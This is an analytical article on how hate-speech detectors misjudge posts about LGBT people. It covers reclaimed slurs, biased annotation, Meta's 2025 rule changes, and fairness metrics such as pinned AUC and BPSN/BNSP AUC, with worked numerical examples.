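Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 scores for recognising reclaimed uses rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service, but fell for Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model. Adding the definitions changed fewer labels for GPT-4o on the f-word than for any other combination of model and slur. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have fixed rules, so their operators cannot adjust them this way.

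The longer prompt also told the general-purpose models to assume that each post's author belonged to the community, as the annotators had done when they labelled the posts for reclamation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this assumption, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the definitions.

Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With these average drops, a reclaimed post at 0.60 would fall below the cut-off of 0.5, and so would a derogatory post at 0.55. The model made fewer false positives partly because it became less likely to flag slurs in general.

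### Leniency also has victims

A detector that lets more slurs through will leave more abuse for LGBT people to read. Among the English posts in the MultiPRIDE test data that contained the full form of the f-slur, 48 were reclaimed uses and 422 were not. Some of the 422 were harmless for other reasons, such as quoting an insult, but a rule that passed every post containing the word would also let through a lot of hostility.

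Reclaimed slurs can hurt people even when they are used in a friendly way. *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, a conference talk on how people process reclaimed slurs, reports experimental evidence that reclamation weakens a slur's force but does not remove it. People outside the conversation may not know that the author is joking, or may have heard the word mostly during assaults. In the IYKYK interviews, one participant wondered whether removing a post to spare one reader was worth harming the people who had used the word with good intentions.

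Insiders can also use a slur with hostility. Dorn and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to judge an insider's post harmful when it applied the slur to someone else. For example, if a gay man uses the f-slur to mock another man for being effeminate, the target may experience the post as homophobic abuse.

Meta's rules try to judge how a slur is used instead of who uses it. They allow slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way", according to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). In that case, Meta removed a drag performer's post for a playful description of themselves, then restored it after the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised the case.

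The Board had already overturned a similar removal in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), which involved an account devoted to queer Arab culture. Groups the Board consulted in that case warned against declaring any slur universally inoffensive while people may still hear it as an insult. In June 2026 the Board decided five more cases involving slurs in positive contexts, including a clip of a transgender drag queen on a Greek podcast. Such appeals show that the error recurs, but not how common it is or how often software causes it.

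### What it would cost to know the author

Since the author's identity matters so much, detectors could be given information about it. The MultiPRIDE competition tested a limited version of this by supplying the short biographies from users' profiles. Of the 24 entries whose scores Ferrando and colleagues could compare with and without biographies, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Teams blamed uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", for making the useful signals in the post harder to find.

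Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, asked a language model to judge from each user's post and biography whether the user seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or stand in solidarity with it. They then trained a network to reproduce these judgments and combined it with a reclamation detector. The combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system, but neither difference was statistically significant.

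One reason may be that identity only partly determines how someone uses a word. The language model classified 430 Italian posts as coming from LGBTQ+ people or supporters, but only 207 posts in the data contained reclaimed uses. Even if all 207 were among the 430, more than half of the posts attributed to this group contained no reclaimed use. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders can sometimes successfully reclaim a slur.

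Predicting writers' identities could seriously harm their privacy. Tedeschini and Fasulo raise concerns about consent, stereotyping and misclassification, and they state in the notes published with their code that they do not endorse using the tool to identify anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting writers' identities to improve detection because it supports surveillance. A platform that stored such predictions would have a list of people it believed to be gay or transgender, including people who had told nobody. Hackers could steal the list, and a government that punishes homosexuality could demand it.

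The list would also contain many mistakes. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 users are LGBT, and a classifier is right about 80% of people in each group. It would correctly label 4,000 users as LGBT and wrongly label 19,000 others, so 83% of the people on the list would not be LGBT. Abusers could get more lenient treatment by putting a rainbow flag in their biographies, and people who have to hide being gay would miss out on it.

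Less intrusive kinds of context may still help, such as the post being answered or whether the two people often exchange friendly messages. Neither requires estimating anyone's sexuality. Using message history would still require the platform to analyse private relationships, though, and a friendly history doesn't guarantee a friendly post. Chance and Chang suggest sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers. That avoids automated profiling, but reviewers who see only the text have no more context than the model, and the IYKYK results suggest that even insiders would often disagree.

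Platforms could also let readers choose whether to see slurs, so that a post could stay up without reaching people it would hurt. Chance and colleagues warn that this shifts the work of avoiding abuse onto users. A filter based on the word alone would hide reclaimed uses too, so a gay reader who wanted protection from homophobic strangers might not see friends' posts that use the word.

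## Biased labels and disputed definitions

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 posts each about gay men, Muslims and transgender people, and annotators marked 300 posts about each group as hateful. They labelled the posts about gay men and Muslims correctly. But they disliked the idea of gender transition, so the 300 posts they marked about transgender people include 100 harmless ones, such as "I started hormones last week". The labelled abuse rate is the same for all three groups, even though only 200 of the marked posts about transgender people are really attacks.

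Counting the posts about each group would not reveal these labelling errors. A detector that learned the labels perfectly would flag the 100 harmless posts that annotators had marked as hateful. If the same annotators had labelled the test data, the detector's measured false positive rate would be zero for every group, but its true rate for posts about transgender people would be 12.5%, or 100 of 800 harmless posts. Opposite mistakes can also cancel out in the totals. If the annotators had marked 50 harmless posts as hateful and 50 attacks as harmless, the share of posts labelled hateful would be correct even though 100 labels were wrong.

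Collecting more posts helps a detector that has seen only six attacks on a group, but it doesn't correct biased labels, because the same annotators would make the same mistake on the new posts. Different people have to label the posts. Even that only works if the first label was plainly wrong, and well-informed people disagree about the right label for some posts.

### What annotators fail to recognise

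Some labels are wrong because annotators don't know a term. *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, 2022) cites a comment from the Civil Comments corpus that calls gender dysphoria, a distress that many transgender people experience, a "mental order", probably a slip for "disorder". None of the ten annotators marked the comment as concerning LGBT people. They took it to be about mental illness, so a count of comments about transgender people based on their labels would miss it.

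To look for similar cases, the researchers searched 18,948 comments that annotators had not linked to gender or sexual orientation, using terms from a structured vocabulary of more than 14,000 concepts, including over 200 slang words. They found 575 comments (3%) that did concern gender or sexual orientation.

The 3% is a rough figure. It covers gender in general, and one of the examples is about abortion and birth control. Another is "Most liberals are white hon", in which the researchers read "hon" as a slur against transgender people, though it probably means "honey". They also treated a group as unrecognised if fewer than half of the annotators marked it, so a comment containing the word "gay" qualified even though four out of ten had marked it. However, Reyero Lobo and colleagues think a better search would find more such comments.

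Annotators answered separate questions about toxicity and identity, so one who missed the identity group in a comment may still have judged its toxicity correctly. But an annotator who has never heard of gender dysphoria will find it hard to tell whether a comment mentioning it is an insult or a medical remark.

Few annotators are likely to know the subject firsthand. Excell and Al Moubayed report in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection* that women made 34% of the annotations in a widely used corpus of Wikipedia comments, and that fewer than 0.1% of annotators gave their gender as "other". This suggests that non-binary people had almost no influence on the labels, but it isn't a count of transgender annotators, since a transgender woman may well have answered "female".

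### LGBTQ raters and other raters

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested whether LGBTQ people label the same comments differently from other raters. They took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, of which a third mentioned LGBTQ people, a third mentioned African Americans, and a third mentioned neither. They recruited three pools of American raters: LGBTQ people, African Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment.

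On average, LGBTQ raters were slightly stricter than control raters on all five questions. The control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ raters, so if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 9.6% toxic. The gap was larger for attacks on someone's identity (an odds ratio of 0.905) and for threats (0.820). With 382,500 ratings, even small differences are statistically significant.

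The pools disagreed more on individual comments. On 12.5% of them, their average toxicity ratings were at least one point apart on a scale from −2 to 1. LGBTQ raters were more lenient about as often as they were stricter, which is why the overall averages were so close.

Some of the large disagreements between the pools are due to chance. If people are evenly split between rating a comment "toxic" (−1) and "not toxic" (1), the average ratings of two random groups of five from the same population will differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of those where the pools' averages matched exactly. But they had selected two thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is close to what a random selection would give.

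The most extreme disagreements are harder to attribute to chance, because the comments' content helps explain them. One comment described homosexuality and "transgender sex" as "deviations from normal human behavior". All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. A detector trained only on the control raters' labels would tend to miss the first comment and flag the second. These examples come from the 100 largest disagreements, so they illustrate how such labels can affect a detector but not how often this happens.

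Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model on each of the three pools' ratings, using the same comments so that only the labels differed. One comment expressed support for "the LGBT cause" and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The model trained on control raters' labels scored it 0.520, and the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored it 0.115. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model would flag the comment and the second would not.

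The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control model on one test and worse on another. On HateCheck, it ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the control model. On the Civil Comments test set, it did so 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the control model. Raters recruited without regard to identity labelled that test set, so a model trained on similar raters' labels has an advantage there even if those labels are wrong.

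LGBTQ raters can also be wrong, and LGBTQ people often disagree with one another, for example about reclaimed slurs. Goyal and colleagues note that members of marginalised groups can be biased against their own communities. Still, their experiment is the clearest evidence that changing the labels on the same posts can change how a detector scores a harmless comment about gay people.

### Stereotypes about the group in the post

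Annotators' prejudices, as well as their knowledge, may affect how they label text. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for the influence of stereotypes at three stages: individual annotators' judgments, a finished corpus, and the errors of detectors trained on it. They used a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability). The studies of annotators and of the corpus found effects in opposite directions, so quoting only one can misrepresent the paper.

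In the first study, 857 American adults with no special training rated eight groups, including gay people, on warmth (friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness) and competence (intelligence). They then labelled 56 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, seven about each group. The researchers had picked these posts because the corpus's original annotators disagreed about them.

Participants gave 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point they gave it on the eight-point competence scale. Warmth ratings made no significant difference. The effect of competence is small. Someone who marked three of the seven posts about a group as hateful when rating its competence at 1 would be expected to mark about 3.7 when rating it at 8. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people protect groups they respect and overlook attacks on the others. If so, stereotypes lead annotators to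 miss abuse, which is the opposite of the mistake in the thought experiment. The result is a correlation, though, and people who think well of a group may also differ in other ways, such as how many of its members they know.

The second study used the whole Gab Hate Corpus, which 18 trained annotators, mostly young, educated and liberal, had labelled. The researchers measured stereotypes from ordinary text rather than by asking the annotators, using GloVe word vectors to calculate how closely each group's name resembled words related to competence and warmth. Posts that mentioned groups with low competence scores were more likely to be labelled "hate" by a majority of annotators, the reverse of the first study's result. The annotators also disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores for competence or warmth.

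The paper offers two explanations for the reversal. The annotators' training and backgrounds may have made them especially alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Or Gab's users may attack those groups more, in which case the labels are correct and the corpus has a high rate of abuse against them. The researchers controlled for how often each group appeared, but that doesn't separate the two explanations, because a group can appear often without attracting much abuse. The second study is therefore weak evidence of biased labelling.

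In the third study, the researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and a simpler word-based model on the corpus, each 100 times on a random 80% of the posts, and tested them on the rest. All three were more likely to wrongly flag posts that mentioned a group stereotyped as cold or incompetent. BERT and the word-based model missed more hate in posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as incompetent, while RoBERTa missed more in posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as competent.

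BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual". It missed hate most often in posts that mentioned "homosexual", with an error ratio of 0.49. These figures may depend on very few posts. Each post would land in the test set about 20 times over 100 runs, and "non-binary" came up only 13 times in total, so it probably appeared in a single post.

The third study also has a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix, because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues counted a detector's answer as an error when it differed from the annotators' majority vote. If the majority were biased against a group, a detector would seem more accurate if it copied the bias than if it avoided it. The stereotypes could also have reached BERT and RoBERTa through the text used to train them before the Gab posts, or through a high abuse rate in the corpus. So the three studies don't establish that annotators'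 stereotypes cause detectors' errors. Their strongest finding is that ordinary people's views of a group slightly affect what they call hate speech about it.

### Meta changes its rules

Even a knowledgeable and fair-minded annotator needs a definition to apply, and definitions change. On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them rules on hateful conduct (Schneider 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The February 2024 version banned calling people "mentally ill" or "abnormal" because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* now allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". The table applies both versions to some invented statements.

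| Statement | February 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | banned | allowed |
| "Muslims are mentally ill" | banned | banned |
| "Transgender people do not exist" | banned | no longer on the list of banned attacks |
| "My religion says gay people shouldn't teach" | banned | allowed |
| "Gay people are paedophiles" | banned | banned |

Meta said it wanted to allow political and religious debate. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "mission creep" had made the rules "too restrictive and too prone to over-enforcement", in a post quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. He argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress.

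LGBT organisations objected to both the content and the wording of Meta's new rules. GLAAD, an American advocacy group that monitors how the media treat LGBTQ people, called the rules' term "transgenderism" a hateful neologism that treats being transgender as an ideology. Lambda Legal's *Protect the Most Vulnerable in Our Communities* (2025) accused Meta of tacitly permitting abuse that shuts down the free exchange of ideas. The digital rights group EFF at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes mistakes, and pointed out that some of those mistakes had censored LGBTQ content. After seeing the new rules, EFF condemned them as selective free speech that mainly made room for attacks on LGBTQ people.

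Others thought the old rules had suppressed legitimate argument. Gomez's *Meta Ends ‘Fact-Checking’ Program, Good News for Religious Liberty* (2025), written for First Liberty Institute, a legal group that represents religious clients, said that technology companies had used vague policies against "hate" to silence religious messages. His examples include a Texas church whose advertising account Facebook closed and later restored, but he doesn't say that a hate speech rule was the reason. Women's Liberation Front's *WoLF Comment to Meta Oversight Board on Proposed Ban on ‘Misgendering’* asked Meta to protect the right to state a person's sex and to argue for single-sex spaces. Linda Blade, a Canadian athletics coach, wrote in a public comment in the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) that a person who calls a transgender woman "he" may be describing biology as they understand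 it, and that it is preposterous to assume hatred.

Each side in the dispute over misgendering and claims that LGBT people are mentally ill says that the other's preferred rules silence people. They disagree partly about whether such remarks attack people or express an opinion about an idea. Meta's definition of hateful conduct covers attacks on people but generally not on concepts, and many of the disputed posts could be either.

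The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell a biased label from a disputed definition. The case concerned two videos from 2024, one of a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom and the other of a transgender girl winning a race. The captions described them as a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and a "boy who thinks he's a girl". All members agreed that Meta's new rules allowed both posts. Most found that the old rules did too, because the captions did not say that transgender people in general don't exist. A minority found that both posts broke the old rules because they dismissed transgender identity as a delusion and called for exclusion.

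The members had far more time and information than a crowd worker, and they still disagreed about what one written rule meant. They also learned of exceptions that Meta had not published. Meta had already told its reviewers to allow calls to exclude transgender athletes from sports, and it let its policy specialists allow calls to exclude transgender people from bathrooms. An outside researcher who labelled such posts using the public rules would have marked as violations some posts that Meta's reviewers had been told to leave up.

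The Board upheld Meta's decisions to leave up both videos, but it asked the company to drop the word "transgenderism" from its new rules and to assess how those rules might harm LGBT people. Meta replied in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025) that it had assessed the risks before changing the rules and was considering the wording. The word was still in the rules in late November 2026.

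### One detector, two error rates

Changing the rules changes a detector's measured error rates even if the detector stays the same. Suppose 1,000 posts mention LGBT people and 100 of them break the rules of February 2024, including 40 that break them only by calling gay or transgender people mentally ill or abnormal. A detector flags 90 of the 100, including 36 of the 40, and 45 of the other 900.

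| | February 2024 rules | January 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 54 |
| Posts the rules allow | 900 | 940 |
| Of these, flagged | 45 | 81 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 8.6% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 40% |

The detector gave every post the same score before and after the change. But the 36 posts that were correct flags on January 6 became false positives the next day, so over-flagging rose by nearly three quarters. Someone who thinks the old rules suppressed legitimate argument would say the detector had been over-flagging all along, while someone who agrees with GLAAD would say the new figure counts 36 correct flags as mistakes.

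The change can also make a detector look better. Suppose another detector behaves the same way except that it flags none of the 40 posts. It misses 46 of 100 violations under the old rules and 6 of 60 under the new ones, so its false negative rate falls from 46% to 10%. A platform could therefore report a large drop in missed hate speech even though gay and transgender users would see exactly the same posts.

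Researchers can avoid this by stating one definition and applying it to both periods, but the choice of definition still affects the result. For example, Goyal's raters were divided over a comment about "deviations from normal human behavior." The 2024 rules banned calling people abnormal, so an annotator who read the comment as being about gay and transgender people would have marked it as a violation. Under the 2025 rules, the same annotator would mark it as allowed.

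Existing corpora also preserve the definitions their annotators used. A detector trained on labels that follow the 2024 rules will over-flag by the 2025 rules, and labelling more posts under the same instructions won't correct this. A language model that reads the rules with each post can follow a new version at once, if it applies the definition evenly to every group. The counts used to describe a corpus depend on the definition too. If annotators relabelled the 1,000 posts in the example under the new rules, the volume of abuse aimed at LGBT people would fall from 100 to 60 and the abuse rate from 10% to 6%.

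## How disparities between groups are measured

Researchers who agree on a definition and trust their labels still have to choose how to compare groups. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same detector, and a small or badly designed test can produce a gap by chance. The invented examples below assume that every label is correct.

### Error rates for each group

The simplest approach is to calculate the two error rates separately for each group g:

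FPR(g) = harmless posts about g that the detector flags ÷ all harmless posts about g

FNR(g) = hateful posts about g that the detector misses ÷ all hateful posts about g

If a detector flags 60 of 400 harmless posts about gay people and 200 of 4,000 harmless posts about other subjects, the false positive rates are 15% and 5%. The detector is three times as likely to flag a harmless post about gay people as a harmless post about another subject.

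These rates correspond to real harms, but they depend on the threshold. Suppose harmless posts about gay people all score between 0.5 and 0.6, and other harmless posts all score below 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rate is zero for both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the rate is 100% for posts about gay people and still zero for the rest. An auditor who tested only at 0.7 would report no disparity, but a website that used 0.5 would remove every harmless post about gay people.

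### Adding up the gaps

A researcher who tests dozens of identity terms ends up with dozens of error rates. Dixon and colleagues condensed them into two numbers. One of them, the false positive equality difference, is:

Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, FPR(t) is the rate on sentences containing the term t, and the sum covers all the terms. The false negative equality difference uses false negative rates in the same way. Both differences are zero if the detector satisfies equality of odds, a fairness criterion that requires each error rate to be the same for every group. For each model, Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the two error rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

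The sum doesn't show which groups are affected or in which direction. The two hypothetical detectors below both have an overall false positive rate of 20% on a test with equal numbers of harmless posts about each of five groups.

| Group | False positive rate, detector 1 | False positive rate, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 60% | 40% |
| Transgender people | 10% | 40% |
| Muslims | 10% | 20% |
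| Women | 10% | 0% |
| Christians | 10% | 0% |
| Equality difference | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Detector 1 severely over-flags posts about one group, while detector 2 over-flags posts about two groups and never wrongly flags posts about two others. A third detector that flagged 60% of harmless posts about every group would have an equality difference of zero. It would still be worse than detector 1 for four groups and no better for gay people.

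The sum also counts chance differences as bias, because absolute values don't cancel out. Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is 10% for each of 50 terms, and the test has 50 harmless posts per term. Random variation alone would produce an equality difference of about 1.7. With 1,000 posts per term, it would still be about 0.4. So two equality differences are comparable only if they come from tests with the same terms and similar numbers of posts.

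### AUC and pinned AUC

AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(score of a random hateful post > score of a random harmless post)

Suppose two hateful posts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless posts score 0.75 and 0.2. The hateful post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two kinds of post perfectly.

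A separate AUC for each group can completely hide over-flagging. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with simulated comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short". Their imaginary model gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. The AUC is 0.93 for each word, because toxic comments mostly outscore harmless ones that contain the same word. The AUC for all the comments together is only 0.79, because harmless "short" comments outscore many toxic comments containing the other two words. This lower AUC indicates a problem but doesn't identify the word responsible.

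Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed pinned AUC, which mixes comments about one group with an equally large sample of all comments:

Pinned AUC(t) = AUC(sample of comments containing t + equally large sample of all comments)

In the simulation, pinned AUC is lowest for "short", at 0.79, which correctly shows that "short" is the word with the problem. It also falls from 0.93 to 0.84 for "tall" and "average", because the sample of all comments includes ones with "short". The pinned AUC equality difference sums the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC, and it has the same drawbacks as the other two equality differences.

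Borkan and colleagues, including the inventors of pinned AUC, later found that the metric is unreliable when groups have different abuse rates. The mixed sample contains four kinds of hateful-harmless pairs, and the abuse rate determines how many there are of each. The table shows a hypothetical detector that over-flags posts about a group, so a hateful post from the general sample scores higher than a harmless post about the group only 70% of the time. In the general sample, 10% of posts are hateful.

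| Source of the hateful post | Source of the harmless post | Chance that the hateful post scores higher | Share of pairs if the group's abuse rate is 10% | Share of pairs if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the group | the group | 0.95 | 25% | 26% |
| the group | general sample | 0.99 | 25% | 59% |
| general sample | the group | 0.70 | 25% | 4% |
| general sample | general sample | 0.95 | 25% | 10% |
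| **Pinned AUC** | | | **0.90** | **0.96** |

The detector treats the two groups identically, but pinned AUC makes it look much better for the group with more abuse. The pairs that reveal over-flagging make up a quarter of all pairs when 10% of a group's comments are abusive, but only 4% when 60% are. Since a high abuse rate in the training corpus is also a likely cause of over-flagging, pinned AUC could hide the problem for the groups most likely to have it. This mattered less in the original experiment because Dixon and colleagues put each identity term into the same invented sentences, half of them toxic.

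### Separating over-flagging from under-flagging

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three measures that each use only one kind of pair. In the measures' names, "positive" means toxic, "negative" means harmless, "subgroup" means comments about the group, and "background" means all other comments. In the formulas, D+ and D− are the toxic and harmless background comments, and Dg+ and Dg− are the toxic and harmless comments about the group.

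| Measure | Formula | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | AUC(Dg− + Dg+) | the detector confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | AUC(D+ + Dg−) | over-flagging: harmless comments about the group outscore toxic ones elsewhere |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | AUC(D− + Dg+) | under-flagging: toxic comments about the group score below harmless ones elsewhere |

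In the next example, a detector scores eight posts about each of three subjects. The background is the posts about football.

| Subject | Scores of hateful posts | Scores of harmless posts | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | | | |
| Gay people | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
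| Transgender people | 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A threshold of 0.5 classifies every post about football correctly, but it flags three of the four harmless posts about gay people and misses all four attacks on transgender people. The low BPSN AUC reflects the false positives, and the low BNSP AUC reflects the missed attacks.

The subgroup AUC is 1 for both groups, so a separate threshold for each group would fix the problem, for example 0.8 for posts about gay people and 0.1 for posts about transgender people. If the subgroup AUC were low, no threshold could fix the problem.

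A group's abuse rate has no systematic effect on these three measures, but they can miss a disparity that matters in practice. Suppose every hateful post scores above 0.6, harmless posts about gay people score up to 0.55, and other harmless posts score up to 0.4. All three AUCs are 1 because every hateful post outscores every harmless one. Yet a website that flags posts scoring above 0.5 would wrongly flag some harmless posts about gay people but no others.

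To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added two measures called average equality gaps. The positive one compares toxic comments about the group with toxic comments in the background:

Positive average equality gap = 1/2 − P(score of a random toxic background comment > score of a random toxic comment about the group)

The negative one makes the same comparison for harmless comments. Both are 0 if neither set tends to score higher, 0.5 if every comment about the group outscores every background comment, and −0.5 in the opposite case. They can reveal a shift in scores too small to affect the AUCs, but a shift may do no harm if the site's threshold is far from the scores involved. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments don't overlap, none of the five measures shows when a detector spreads the group's scores more widely around the same average.

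### Why a detector cannot satisfy every measure

Suppose 20% of posts about gay people and 2% of posts about Buddhists are hateful, and a detector catches 80% of the hateful posts and flags 10% of the harmless ones in each group. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts about each group.

| | Gay people | Buddhists |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged (80%) | 160 | 16 |
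| Harmless posts | 800 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged (10%) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 24% | 11% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 14% |
| F1 for hateful posts | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The error rates are identical for both groups, so the detector is fair by equality of odds. But it flags more than twice as many posts about gay people as about Buddhists, which might look like discrimination against gay people. Its flags on posts about Buddhists are usually wrong, which might look like discrimination against Buddhists.

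Making the flags equally reliable would make the error rates unequal. For 67% of the flags on posts about Buddhists to be correct, with 16 hateful posts still caught, the detector could flag only eight of the 980 harmless posts, or 0.8%. A harmless post about gay people would then be 12 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless post about Buddhists.

The reason is a simple identity that holds for every group:

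correct flags ÷ false flags = ((1 − FNR) ÷ FPR) × (hateful posts ÷ harmless posts)

For gay people, the ratio of correct to false flags is 8 × 0.25 = 2, or two correct flags for each false one. For Buddhists, it is 8 × 0.0204 = 0.16. If two groups have the same error rates but different abuse rates, only the last factor differs, so their flags can't be equally reliable unless the detector never flags a harmless post, which makes every flag correct for both groups, or never catches a hateful one, which makes every flag wrong.

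In 2017, Chouldechova proved that this conflict exists, in work on predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a related result for scores in 2016. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that a post is hateful, whatever the group, and likewise for other scores. Then the groups can match on both the average score of hateful posts and the average score of harmless posts only if they have equal rates of hateful posts or the detector makes perfect predictions.

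These proofs mean that an auditor has to decide which comparison fits the harm in question. They don't justify a high false positive rate for harmless posts about gay people. The false positive rate matters most to someone worried that a site will remove a harmless post. A moderator deciding how much to trust a flag cares more about the share of flags that are correct. If many posts about a group are abusive, that share can be high even when the detector wrongly flags many of the harmless ones.

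The F1 scores in the table also differ widely despite the equal error rates, so comparing F1 between groups can be misleading if the groups have different abuse rates. Yoder and colleagues avoided this problem in their transfer experiment by making 30% of every group's corpus hateful.

### Invented sentences and real posts

The result also depends on the test posts. Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 test sentences from their templates. Researchers know the right label for each template sentence because they wrote it, and they can give every group the same sentences and the same share of hateful ones. But people rarely write so simply. The number of sentences also exaggerates the evidence, because a detector that misclassifies one template may make the same error with dozens of identity terms.

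Testing a detector on real posts shows how it handles what people write, but the labels are less certain. *Measuring Hate Speech* has 135,556 sets of ratings from 7,912 annotators, about 3.4 per comment. Its main measure of hatefulness is a continuous score based on ten questions. To calculate a false positive rate, a researcher has to decide which scores count as hateful, so the rate depends on that threshold as well as the detector's.

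Real posts about some groups are harder to classify than posts about others. If harmless posts about gay people contain more reclaimed slurs than harmless posts about Christians, a detector could have a higher false positive rate for gay people even if it doesn't react to the word "gay". The people whose posts it flags are harmed either way, so real posts are better for measuring how much harm a detector does, but worse for finding out why it flags one group more often.

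A third option is to test detectors on generated text. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six language models instructions such as "say something positive" and "say something toxic" about 34 groups. They discarded refusals, and three of the researchers labelled the remaining 7,838 texts. They then compared eight detectors on these texts and on the comments from Measuring Hate Speech.

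Perspective had a higher F1 score for gay people than for straight people on human comments (0.804 versus 0.757), but a lower one on generated texts (0.667 versus 0.834). An auditor who used only one of these sources could have concluded that Perspective worked better for gay people or much worse, depending on the source. Shen and colleagues suggest that differences in vocabulary may explain the reversal.

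### Swapping only the group

Identity-swapped tests are meant to isolate the effect of the group's name. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) uses HateCheck, whose sentences name seven groups: women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. HateCheck has 553 templates with a target group, but only 421 have a version for every group. Of the other 132, 81 test reclaimed slurs and 30 test words that are slurs in one sense and harmless in another.

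A raw comparison of error rates would therefore give some groups harder sentences. Wang and Song used only the 421 shared templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, and calculated each group's excess error:

Δ(g) = (1 ÷ |T|) × Σ over templates t of [ e(t, g) − (1 ÷ (|G| − 1)) × Σ over other groups h of e(t, h) ]

T is the set of templates, G is the set of seven groups, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies group g's version of template t and 0 otherwise. The excess was calculated separately for hateful templates, where an error is a missed attack, and for harmless ones, where an error is a false positive.

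Suppose a hateful template has seven versions, each attacking a different group, and a model misses only the version about transgender people. The template adds 1 − 0 = 1 to the sum for transgender people, where 0 is the share of the other six versions that the model missed. If the model also misses the version about gay people, that share rises to 1/6 and the template adds 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. If the model misses all seven, the template adds 0, because the model did equally badly for every group.

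The formula simplifies to the group's error rate minus the average error rate of the other six groups on the shared templates. For example, if a model misses 30 of the 325 attacks on transgender people and 10 of the 325 on each other group, the excess is 9.23% − 3.08%, or about 6.2 percentage points. The main safeguard is therefore leaving out templates that exist only for some groups, which shrank or eliminated most of the apparent gaps in false positive rates.

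Wang and Song estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random sets of templates, keeping all seven versions of each template together. This is the right approach because the versions are not independent evidence. In one table caption, they give the number of hateful templates as 96, which is the number of harmless ones, but the error rates they report are consistent with 325 hateful templates.

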